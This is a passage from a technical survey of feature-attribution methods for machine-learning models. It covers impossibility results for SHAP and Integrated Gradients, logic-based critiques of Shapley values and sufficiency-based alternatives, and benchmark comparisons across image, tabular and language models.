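A perfect rule scores 1 on both. A user who ignores the attribution and tosses a fair coin gets 0.5 and 0.5, and one who always answers "falls" gets 0 and 1. Guessing always gives a total of 1. The theorem is that, for any complete and linear method and any decision rule,

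specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

The same bound holds for any other pair of local behaviors, such as "flat" and "sloping". It requires linearity only in a limited sense: if a model is a sum of separate functions of the features, each feature must get the score that its own function would get alone. There are two further assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline has some weight outside the neighborhood the user is asking about. A black image usually meets this condition, and so does a set of training examples if even one of them lies outside the neighborhood.
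- The possible models include ones that behave in either of the two ways near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size can do this. Linear models can't, because their slope is the same everywhere, and for them an attribution does reveal the local behavior.

### How the proof works

The proof constructs two models that differ in exactly the way the user cares about but have the same attribution:

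1. Consider a model that depends on feature j alone. By linearity and completeness, every other feature gets zero, and feature j gets f(x) minus the average of f over the baseline.
2. Near the input, make f follow the first local behavior, which also fixes f(x). Away from the input, f is free, so bend it there until the average over the baseline gives the desired score.
3. Do the same for the second local behavior, with the same score.

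The decision rule receives the same φ from both models, so it outputs "falls" with the same probability h(φ) for each. Specificity is then at most 1 − h(φ) and sensitivity at most h(φ), so their sum is at most 1.

For example, let the input be 1, the baseline 0, the neighborhood 0.8 to 1.2, and the desired score 5. In the neighborhood, let the rising model equal x and the falling model equal 2 − x. Both give 1 at the input, so both must output −4 at the baseline. A straight line can connect −4 at x = 0 to each model's value at x = 0.8, with a slope of 6 for the rising model and 6.5 for the falling one. A small ReLU network can represent either function.

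Conversely, the same construction can produce two models that are identical near the input but receive any two different scores, because they behave differently on inputs far from it.

The result also applies to some methods that do not satisfy completeness. When a model depends on only one feature, occlusion and the Banzhaf value also equal f(x) minus the average baseline output, so the same two models are counterexamples for them.

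The plain gradient does better than SHAP and Integrated Gradients on very local questions. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, in a small enough neighborhood, it can perfectly separate nearly flat models from models with a clear slope, while the other two methods can't. But the user usually doesn't know how small the neighborhood has to be, and a saturated network can have a gradient of zero right next to a steep slope.

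### Worst cases and typical cases

One objection is that the theorem concerns the worst case. A decision rule fails if it is wrong about a single model in F₀ or F₁, even a strange one that training might rarely produce.

Bilodeau and colleagues give some evidence that the failures are not rare. They consider the family axⁿ − x, which includes x² − x, and draw a at random from a standard normal distribution. For n = 2, an input of 1, and a baseline distribution with mean 0 and mean square 0.5, the score of x is 0.5a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. These have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 2, which happens 29% of the time.

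They also tested real networks. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of them tabular and three of them images, and explained 20 test examples per network. For each feature, they varied its value by up to 10% of its range in both directions and recorded the output. They then asked whether the attributions predicted two results:

- Direction: whether raising the feature gave a higher average output than lowering it.
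- Sensitivity to the feature: whether the output varied more than it did in 80% of a comparison set of such changes.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on the images every method performed about as well as guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks for tabular data were simple enough for a gradient to remain accurate over the whole range tested.

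The direction test is weaker evidence against SHAP than it seems, because it predicted that raising a feature would raise the output whenever the feature's score was above some cutoff. Even in a linear model, where feature i's score is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), the sign of the score depends on whether the feature is above or below its average, μᵢ. If a higher income raises the output, an applicant with a below-average income still gets a negative score for income. Dividing the score by xᵢ − μᵢ would recover the slope, but the test didn't do this.

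This may also explain why Integrated Gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with its average. No value lies below the minimum, so in a linear model the score has the same sign as the slope. The theorem still holds, because it allows decision rules that make this correction. The experiment also reflects how people use attributions in practice, as Bilodeau and colleagues cite two studies that used SHAP or Integrated Gradients to choose which features to adjust for fairness.

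The image results have a narrower meaning. Each test used ten single pixels as features, and few people read a heat map to learn what would happen if one pixel became slightly brighter.

### Asking the network directly

A user with a precise question about nearby inputs can run the network on them. For example, to find out whether a higher income would reverse a refusal, the user can enter a higher income.

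Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how many runs are enough to detect whether a network reacts to a feature at all. Suppose the normal output is 0, and the output can't change faster than L per unit of the feature. If it reaches ε somewhere in a range of width δ, it must differ from 0 over a stretch about 2ε/L wide, as long as the peak is not at the edge of the range. Each random query therefore has a chance of about 2ε/(Lδ) of finding a change, and n queries give

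sensitivity = 1 − [1 − 2ε/(Lδ)]ⁿ

The specificity is 1, because a single changed output proves that the network reacts. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of queries needed rises exponentially when features have to change together. For a watermark covering ten pixels, a sensitivity of 90% takes about 20,000 queries under similar conditions.

Querying also requires the user to specify which features may change and by how much. An attribution leaves this choice implicit in the baseline. For x² − x, the score of 0 is correct for the baseline x = 0, because resetting x from 1 to 0 leaves the output unchanged.

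Defenders of Shapley values can therefore accept the theorem and say that the values measure contributions relative to a baseline and were never meant to describe the effects of small changes. This is a good defense of the methods, but it doesn't justify the clinical inference from a score near zero. The theorem covers only the marginal version of SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues expect similar results for the conditional version but haven't proved them.

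### Features that no minimal rule needs

Another line of criticism is based on logic. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features have. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature from it would break the guarantee. Each minimal sufficient set gives a rule of the form "if these features have these values, the prediction is this".

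Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. An irrelevant feature also never appears in a minimal set of changes that would alter the prediction. Huang and Marques-Silva found that Shapley values can be zero for relevant features and large for irrelevant ones.

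*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) works through a classifier with four yes-or-no features. It could be an alarm that sounds (output 1) if the power is on and exactly one of three sensors reports a fault. The power is currently on and no sensor reports a fault, so the alarm is silent (output 0).

Three quiet sensors guarantee silence whether the power is on or off. If any sensor is free to change, the alarm could sound. The three sensors are therefore the only minimal sufficient set, and the power is irrelevant.

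To compute Shapley values, let each unknown feature take either value with equal probability, independently of the others. The payoff of a coalition is the average output:

| Sensors known to be quiet | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payoff if the power is unknown | 0.1875 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Payoff if the power is known to be on | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Marginal contribution of the power | 0.1875 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

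For instance, if two sensors are known to be quiet and the power is known to be on, the alarm sounds only if the third sensor reports a fault, which has a probability of 0.5. In a random order, the power is equally likely to join after 0, 1, 2 or 3 sensors, so its Shapley value is the average of the last row, 0.172. The payoff falls from 0.1875 to 0 overall, so the sensors' values sum to −0.1875 − 0.172 = −0.359, or −0.120 each. The power therefore has the largest score in absolute terms, although it is the irrelevant feature.

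Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) proved in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* that such functions exist for any number of features from four up. The gap would also grow with ten sensors instead of three, as the power would score 0.090 and each sensor about −0.010.

The positive score has a sensible interpretation, since learning that the power is on makes an alarm more likely until the sensors rule it out. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this defense because the power plays no role in keeping or changing the current prediction. That is also true, but it is a separate question from whether learning that the power is on makes an alarm more likely.

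### How much the counterexamples prove

Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 62% of them, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one of the 16 possible inputs, and in 1.9% an irrelevant feature ranked first for at least one input. Counted over all inputs to all functions, the first problem occurred in at most 10% of cases and the second in 0.16%. Most of these functions are arbitrary lists of zeros and ones, so these frequencies are weak evidence about trained networks.

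The scores also depend on the assumed probabilities. *The Explanation Game* (2025), a later paper on the same problem, also assumes that features are independent and that all their values are equally likely. If the alarm's power were on 99% of the time, its score would fall to 0.003, while each sensor would get −0.125. The power ranks first only if it is on less than about 65% of the time. But its score reaches zero only if it is always on, so some conflict with relevance remains.

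More realistic probabilities don't remove the opposite error, in which a feature that determines the output gets an attribution of zero. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a model of two yes-or-no features whose output is 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, the output is −0.5 if x₂ = 0 and 1.5 if x₂ = 1. At the input (1, 1), x₁ alone guarantees the output. Yet its Shapley value is 0, because it raises the average output by 0.25 when it is added first and lowers it by 0.25 when it is added after x₂. x₂ therefore gets the whole difference between the output and the average prediction. The paper also describes similar cases in which the inputs are continuous and the output has no jumps.

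### Payoffs that respect relevance

In 2023, Marques-Silva and Huang concluded that the use of Shapley values for explanation was fundamentally flawed. Létoffé and colleagues now blame the payoff. They keep Shapley's formula and replace the average output with

v(S) = 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction, and 0 otherwise

In the alarm example, each sensor gets 1/3 and the power gets 0. In the two-feature example, x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. Adding a feature can't make a sufficient set insufficient, so marginal contributions are never negative and can't cancel out. A feature therefore scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant.

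Sufficiency leaves room for other scores as well. Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, proposed three that use only the minimal sufficient sets. The Holler-Packel index counts the sets that contain a feature, the Deegan-Packel index gives smaller sets more weight, and the Responsibility index considers only the smallest one. Their example is a lender that approves anyone who is over 20 and borrowing for education, anyone with a credit score above 700, and anyone with more than 50,000 in the bank. For an applicant who qualifies in all three ways, the results are:

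| Score | Age | Purpose | Credit score | Bank balance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holler-Packel | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deegan-Packel | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Responsibility | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of the sufficiency payoff | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

Each of the three indices is the only one that satisfies its own list of axioms, so changing the payoff does not settle which axioms to choose. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) adds the Banzhaf index to the candidates.

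The repair has drawbacks. Sufficiency scores are never negative, so they can't distinguish evidence for a prediction from evidence against it. They also ignore the size of the output, and for a numerical prediction the user has to choose how large a change in the output counts. A guarantee over all possible inputs is very demanding for an image classifier, because a set of pixels is sufficient only if no setting of the remaining pixels changes the label, including one an attacker designed to fool the network.

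Checking such guarantees is also hard. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classes of classifiers, so no score that respects relevance can be computed quickly in general. For complex models, Létoffé and colleagues therefore check sufficiency only against a sample of inputs. Their program, nuSHAP, took 49 seconds per handwritten digit, compared with 281 for SHAP. But a set of features can pass this check just because no other input in the sample has the same values for those features. If every applicant in the sample has a different income, income alone counts as sufficient for every prediction.

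Létoffé and colleagues measured the overlap between the five highest-ranked features under nuSHAP and SHAP on a scale from 0 to 1. The average overlap was 0.84 for a small dataset of iris flowers, between 0.05 and 0.70 for nine other tabular datasets, and 0 for the digits. They describe this as essentially no correlation, which fits the digits but not the irises.

### What a score of zero means

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, argue that "importance" covers several different questions, and that the clearest way to separate them is to ask when a feature would count as unimportant. In the alarm example, the answers differ even for a single input:

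| Question | Power | Each sensor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can it ever affect the output? | Yes | Yes |
| Would changing it alone change the output now? | No | Yes |
| Does any minimal sufficient set include it? | No | Yes |
| How does it move the average output, according to its Shapley value? | +0.17 | −0.12 |

A feature with a score of zero may have changed the payoff in ways that cancelled out, as x₁ did. The null-feature axiom doesn't rule this out, because it guarantees only that a feature that never changes the payoff gets a score of zero.

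A positive score can also mislead, because methods such as SAGE can credit a feature for predictive power that it no longer adds once the other features are known. Raskutti and colleagues describe a chain in which X₁ influences X₂, X₂ influences X₃, and X₃ influences the outcome. X₁ gets a positive score, but someone who already measures X₃ could stop measuring it. X₁ might still matter to a user who wants to change the outcome, since intervening on it would affect everything further down the chain.

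Raskutti and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't benchmark methods against one another unless the methods target the same kind of irrelevance. By that standard, the low overlap between SHAP and nuSHAP on the digits is not evidence against either method.

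## How the methods compare in experiments

No one knows the correct attribution for an ordinary photograph, so researchers have to test attribution methods indirectly. No method based on Shapley values, gradients or information ranks first in every published comparison. The rankings depend on the network, how the test removes features, and whether the test accounts for the signs of the scores.

### Tests that remove features

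The deletion and insertion tests depend only on the order of the feature scores. In the deletion test, the researcher removes features from the highest score down, runs the network after each step, and averages the outputs. A low average is good because it means the output fell quickly. In the insertion test, the researcher starts with every feature removed and restores the highest-scoring ones first, so a high average is good. Some studies report the insertion average minus the deletion average.

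In the review "not very good", the Shapley values are −4.33 for "not", 0.67 for "very" and 1.67 for "good". Restoring the words from the highest score down gives outputs of 4, 6 and −2, the best possible insertion result. Removing them in the same order gives −1, −1 and 0. Removing "very" first, then "good", gives a better deletion result of −3, −1 and 0, so no single ranking gives the best result on both tests.

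Even within one test, a single ranking of features may not be best at every step. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) point out in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* that a ranking can be best at every step only if the best set of n features is always part of the best set of n + 1. The function x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃ breaks this condition at the input (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zero, because the best single feature is x₃ but the best pair is x₁ and x₂.

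Sensitivity-n also uses the sizes and signs of the scores. The researcher removes a random set of n features and compares the fall in the output with the sum of the removed features' scores. The result is the correlation between the two over many random sets. For the same review, the correlations are:

| Scores | Removing one word | Removing two words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single removal (−8, 1, −1) | 1.00 | 0.48 |
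| Shapley values (−4.33, 0.67, 1.67) | 0.93 | 0.76 |

Single removal is perfect for n = 1 because its scores are defined as the drops in output, but it does worse than the Shapley values for n = 2.

All three tests measure how well an attribution predicts the network's response to damaged inputs, which can't establish that the network handles the complete input in the same way. Retraining the network adds damaged inputs to its training data, but it takes a lot of computation and changes the network.

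### Object outlines, random weights and known answers

Localization tests compare an attribution with an outline or rectangle that marks the object in a photograph. A common measure is the share of the attribution inside the marked area. Another, the pointing game, counts how often the highest-scoring pixel is on the object. These tests don't use damaged inputs, but they measure only whether the scores lie where a person would expect. As Schulz and colleagues note, a network may recognize a locomotive by the train tracks. An accurate attribution would then highlight the tracks and fail the test.

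In a weight-randomization test, researchers replace the network's weights with random numbers, usually starting from the output layer, and compare the new attribution with the old one. If the two look alike, the method is probably showing something about the image, such as its edges, rather than what the network learned. A method passes if its attribution changes, but this is weak evidence that it explains the network, because a method that produced random noise would also pass.

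With synthetic data, researchers can compare explanations directly with a correct answer, because they decide which features determine the label. This works only if the network has learned the intended rule. The correct answer also depends on a baseline, and the tasks are much simpler than real ones.

### The information bottleneck and gradient methods

In 2020 Schulz and colleagues tested IBA, which measures information by adding noise to a hidden layer, on the image classifiers ResNet-50 and VGG-16. In the first test, they replaced square tiles of each image with a constant color, once starting with the highest-scoring tiles and once with the lowest, and measured the area between the two curves of the classifier's output. In the second, they used 11,849 photographs with a rectangle around the object. For a rectangle of n pixels, they calculated what fraction of the n highest-scoring pixels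 lay inside it.

| Method | Tiles, ResNet-50 | Tiles, VGG-16 | Rectangle, ResNet-50 | Rectangle, VGG-16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random scores | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Gradient | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.259 | 0.276 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.401 | 0.420 | 0.372 | 0.396 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.485 | 0.438 | 0.439 | 0.399 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.565 | 0.555 | 0.468 | 0.419 |
| IBA | 0.572 | 0.582 | 0.620 | 0.593 |

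Guided Grad-CAM combines a coarse map from a late layer with sharpened gradients. The tile results in the table are for tiles 8 pixels wide, but with 14-pixel tiles, Guided Grad-CAM did slightly better than IBA on ResNet-50.

The tile results make IBA look somewhat better than it is, because Schulz and colleagues tuned its settings on this test but used the other methods with their inventors' settings. The rectangle results are less open to that objection, but they depend on the exact measure. When the researchers instead measured the share of the attribution inside the rectangle, the plain gradient came first on ResNet-50, because a few pixels with extreme scores dominated the sum.

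Møller and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with 1,000 photographs and four networks, two of them newer designs. They measured insertion minus deletion, with a blurred image as the starting point for insertion and zeros in place of deleted pixels:

| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ConvNeXt | Vision transformer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0.396 | 0.296 | 0.158 | 0.325 |
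| Integrated Gradients | 0.397 | 0.313 | 0.332 | 0.456 |
| Grad-SHAP | 0.389 | 0.310 | 0.311 | 0.362 |
| RISE | 0.568 | 0.532 | 0.253 | 0.336 |
| IBA | 0.531 | 0.522 | 0.311 | not tested |

Grad-SHAP estimates SHAP values from gradients and is closely related to Expected Gradients. It scored slightly below Integrated Gradients on the three convolutional networks and well below it on the transformer. IBA scored far above Integrated Gradients on the two networks from the 2020 study but slightly below it on ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network. RISE, which averages over random masks, also led on the two older networks but not on ConvNeXt. Møller and colleagues suspect that smooth maps suit the older networks but not those that divide an image into patches. They did not test IBA on the transformer because they knew of no suitable version, although CoIBA had appeared in 2025.

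IBA's behavior under weight randomization also looks different in the two studies. In the 2020 study, randomizing only the last layer reduced the similarity of IBA's maps by about 0.4, where identical maps score 1. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad changed more, while some LRP maps hardly changed even with much of the network randomized. In the 2026 study, IBA's pixel rankings before and after randomization correlated at about −0.3 on VGG-16 and ConvNeXt, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 for Integrated Gradients. A negative correlation means the ranking partly reversed, so the new map was still related to the old one.

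IBA was much more stable when the researchers added slight noise to the image. On ResNet-50 its average change was 0.18, against 1.36 for Integrated Gradients. Stability is useful in practice but does not measure accuracy, because a method that gave every image the same map would be perfectly stable.

### Signs and sizes

Murphy and Shrestha tested gradient methods on 1,000 photographs with ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. They measured insertion minus deletion with pixels ranked by the absolute value of their scores, and again with negative scores set to zero.

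| Method | Size only, ResNet-50 | Positive only, ResNet-50 | Size only, ViT-B/16 | Positive only, ViT-B/16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0.021 | 0.004 | 0.073 | 0.021 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.165 | 0.020 | 0.326 | 0.053 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.080 | 0.076 | 0.164 | 0.209 |
| Expected Gradients | 0.085 | 0.086 | 0.149 | 0.198 |
| Blur-IG | 0.199 | 0.085 | 0.366 | 0.269 |
| Reveal-IG | 0.196 | 0.234 | 0.377 | 0.495 |

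SmoothGrad scores about twice as high as Integrated Gradients in the size-only test and about a quarter as high in the positive-only test. The sign of a gradient shows whether making a pixel brighter would strengthen or weaken the prediction. If a dark nose helps a network recognize a dog, the gradient there is negative even though the nose supports the prediction. Integrated Gradients multiplies the gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, which is also negative for a dark pixel, so the attribution is positive.

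The test with object outlines also used only positive scores, but SmoothGrad beat Integrated Gradients, 0.57 to 0.52 on ResNet-50. SmoothGrad's positive and negative scores probably both cluster on the object. Reveal-IG, which gradually narrows a distribution around the image, scored 0.60.

In the Sensitivity-n test on ResNet-50, the correlation was 0.080 for Reveal-IG, 0.020 for Integrated Gradients, 0.014 for Expected Gradients and −0.001 for SmoothGrad. Even the highest of these correlations accounts for less than 1% of the variation, so none of the methods could usefully predict the effect of removing random pixels. Schulz and colleagues had found similarly low correlations for single pixels, and values of up to about 0.3 for 8-pixel tiles.

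Reveal-IG's results depend heavily on how much noise remains at the end of its path. Murphy and Shrestha reported results for a final standard deviation of 0.25, which gave the highest score on three of the four measures. With a final standard deviation of 1/256, its ResNet-50 scores were 0.104 for size only and 0.124 for positive only, so SmoothGrad would beat it in the first test.

They also compared KernelSHAP with gradient methods on small networks that predict bicycle rentals, California house prices and wine quality. One test restored the features from the highest score down and then from the lowest up, and measured the difference between the average outputs. A correct set of signs should give a large positive difference:

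| Method | Bicycle rentals | House prices | Wine quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KernelSHAP | 1.01 | 2.35 | 1.51 |
| Reveal-IG | 0.97 | 2.18 | 1.44 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.82 | 2.23 | 1.37 |
| Expected Gradients | 0.64 | 2.13 | 1.12 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.13 | −0.39 | −0.66 |

KernelSHAP came first on all three datasets. SmoothGrad's negative results mean that restoring its highest-scoring features first tended to lower the prediction. Yet on the house prices, SmoothGrad was best at finding features whose removal changed the output in either direction, so it found influential features but often gave them the wrong sign.

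### Objects and random weights in a vision transformer

*Playing the Network Backward* tests the Routing Game, which reproduces LRP scores from the moves of two opponents, on ViT-B/16 with 565 photographs. In the last column below, lower values are better, because they mean that the output fell faster as the researchers removed the first 20% of the pixels:

| Method | Share of attribution on the object | Pointing game | Pixel removal |
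| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0.41 | 0.36 | 8.08 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.52 | 0.71 | 7.02 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.57 | 0.96 | 7.50 |
| AttnLRP (LRP for transformers) | 0.64 | 0.86 | 6.43 |
| Routing Game, standard settings | 0.51 | 0.72 | 6.97 |
| Routing Game, tuned | 0.71 | 0.83 | 7.48 |

The researchers tuned the game for localization on 50 other photographs, which raised the share on the object from 0.51 to 0.71 but worsened the pixel-removal result. The paper acknowledges that a sharper map can leave out evidence the network uses outside the object. The same settings also gave the highest share on a second dataset, by 0.46 to 0.41, so the gain was not specific to the original photographs.

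KernelSHAP won the pointing game partly because of how the test handled ties. KernelSHAP divided the image into 80 regions and gave every pixel in a region the same score. The test counted a success if any pixel in the top-scoring region touched the object. When the researchers instead drew one pixel at random from that region, KernelSHAP lost its lead.

The standard Routing Game did worst in the weight-randomization test. After researchers randomized the whole transformer, its maps still had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the originals. But the players' routes through the network differed from the original routes about as much as routes differ between unrelated random networks. The method's calculation therefore depends on the learned weights, but adding up the routes into a map loses much of that dependence.

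### A benchmark with known attributions

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, built a test for geoscientists, who often need networks to find shapes such as clouds or weather fronts. Each image contained the outlines of circles and squares, and a convolutional network had to decide which shape covered more pixels. It was right more than 99% of the time after training on 450,000 images. Relative to a blank image, every pixel of a circle should count in favor of "circles" and every pixel of a square against. The correlations with this answer in the examples were roughly:

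| Method | Correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Composite LRP | 0.8 to 0.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| PatternAttribution | 0.4 |
| LRP with α = 1 and β = 0 | 0.1 to 0.2 |

Composite LRP, which uses different rules in different layers, also came first across many other images, and the α = 1 rule again came last. The α = 1 rule gave circles and squares scores with the same sign, so it couldn't show which shapes supported the answer. Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP got most of the signs right, but their scores were noisy.

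The noise may accurately reflect the network's behavior. Even a highly accurate network can respond more to some pixels of a circle than to others. The benchmark assigns the same importance to every pixel in a shape, so smooth attributions score better even if the network responds unevenly.

A second experiment gives clearer evidence. Mamalakis and colleagues subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the network so that its outputs stayed the same, much like converting temperatures from kelvins to degrees Celsius. The shapes now had a value of 0 and the background −1. Integrated Gradients, still with a baseline of 0, gave the shapes no credit and highlighted the pixels around them. DeepSHAP's scores hardly changed because it takes its reference from the training data. Moving the baseline to −1 would restore the original Integrated Gradients scores exactly, so the error comes from the choice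 of baseline, not from the integration.

The researchers also trained a network to count atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of water vapor, in climate simulations. It had nearly twice as many layers and was right only 62% of the time. Integrated Gradients gave maps too noisy to interpret. No correct map exists for this task, so the experiment can't show whether the clearer maps from other methods were more accurate.

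### Tests on language models

Direct comparisons of Integrated Gradients and SHAP on language models provide weaker evidence. In *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, Kancharla (2026) trained DistilBERT, a small model, to classify the sentiment of movie-review sentences, then applied both methods to it. Integrated Gradients gave stable scores and highlighted words such as "wonderful" and "engaging". KernelSHAP's scores were noisier and varied between runs. Kancharla concluded that Integrated Gradients was the most reliable method in practice.

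The study has no numerical scores, and Kancharla judged the explanations by eye, which can't show whether the model relied on the highlighted words. The methods' design also explains part of the difference in stability, because KernelSHAP relies on random samples and Integrated Gradients with a fixed baseline does not. Judgments of clarity would be more convincing if they came from independent participants, like the radiologists who ranked the selections from L2X, INVASE and REAL-X.

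Numerical tests on language models can have a different flaw when they use the scores as probabilities. In a test of whether the highest-scoring words are sufficient, a word with a score of 0.9 has a 90% chance of staying in the text. Huang and Chan (2026) noticed in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that a method can do well simply by giving every word a high score, because more of the text survives. High scores also help in the opposite test, which removes each word with a probability equal to its score, because more of the text disappears.

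Huang and Chan's correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that all methods keep the same average share of the words. Suppose method A gives three words scores of 0.16, 0.36 and 0.81, and method B gives them 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. Both methods rank the words the same way, but A keeps 44% of them on average and B keeps 63%. Squaring B's scores gives exactly A's, so the corrected test treats the two methods as equal. Huang and Chan repeat this for different target shares and plot the results as a curve.

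The researchers ran the corrected tests on Llama and Mistral models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their own method, which combines gradients with the model's attention, did well when the test removed high-scoring words. When the test kept those words and removed the others, no method was consistently best. The correction equalizes the amount of text removed, but the test still removes a word by replacing its internal representation with zeros, which may suit some methods better than others.

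### Tests that favor their own way of removing features

A removal test can be circular, because a method does well if it removes features in the same way as the test. For example, suppose the model is f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ and the input is (1, 5). If the test replaces features with zero, removing x₁ lowers the output by 3 and removing x₂ lowers it by 5, so the best ranking puts x₂ first. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives these same scores. If the test instead adds random noise to a feature, the effect depends only on the feature's coefficient, and x₁ matters three times as much as x₂. The plain gradient, (3, 1), gives the same ratio.

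Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, proved that for linear models, the methods that score best on the deletion test depend on what replaces the removed features. Integrated Gradients, gradient times input, occlusion and RISE all achieve the best possible score when the replacement is zeros, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad do so when it is uniform noise. Both groups describe the model correctly, so in this case the difference in scores reflects only how the researcher chose to define removal.

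Picard and colleagues then tested more than 15 methods on ResNet-50 with 11 ways of replacing pixels, including noise, single colors and shuffled pixels. The deletion rankings changed greatly with the replacement. The insertion rankings were more stable, but because of a flaw in the test. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of replacement pixels, and about 80% of the score came from images unlike anything in the training data. They conclude that insertion mainly measures how the network handles strange images, and that it favors methods that quickly make the image look normal again.

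Other comparisons have the same problem. Blur-IG, which follows a path from a blurred image to the original, came first in Murphy and Shrestha's size-only test on ResNet-50, but its path started with the same amount of blur that the test used for its replacements. With the usual, stronger blur, Blur-IG did worse on every measure. Murphy and Shrestha also acknowledge that some of their tests on tabular data favor KernelSHAP and feature ablation, because both methods replace features. Checking whether scores add up to the change in output is circular in a different way, because methods that satisfy completeness pass automatically, as Sarpong and Commey point out.

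Møller and colleagues train a network called Ra-NEM to produce rankings that score well on the removal test. During training they replace pixels with zeros, blur or noise, and the test itself uses zeros and blur. Ra-NEM came first on three of the four networks, with a score of 0.607 on ResNet-50, but only fifth on VGG-16. It is a good choice for anyone who wants a ranking that does well on this test, but because it was trained to do so, its high score can't be independent evidence that it explains the network.

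To check whether the replacement mattered, they repeated the test on ConvNeXt with the same replacement for both insertion and deletion:

| Method | Blur, then zeros (main test) | Zeros | Blur | Noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ra-NEM | 0.468 | 0.466 | 0.261 | 0.429 |
| RISE | 0.253 | 0.267 | 0.198 | 0.266 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.332 | 0.191 | 0.160 | 0.138 |

Integrated Gradients beats RISE in the main test but loses to it in all the others. Møller and colleagues describe the ranking as stable, which is true only of the last three columns. Ra-NEM ranks first in every test, though its training included all three replacements.

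Filling the gaps with realistic content doesn't solve the problem either. Picard and colleagues give the example of a network that recognizes huskies by the snow behind them. If a test removes some of the snow, a generative model will fill the gap with more snow, so the output won't fall and a correct attribution will look wrong. They propose using one artificial image per network, designed to make the network's second-to-last layer output zero. This image removed more information than the usual replacements while staying closer to the network's training data. But it is still a particular baseline, so for a linear model, Integrated Gradients with that image as its baseline would again get the best possible deletion score.
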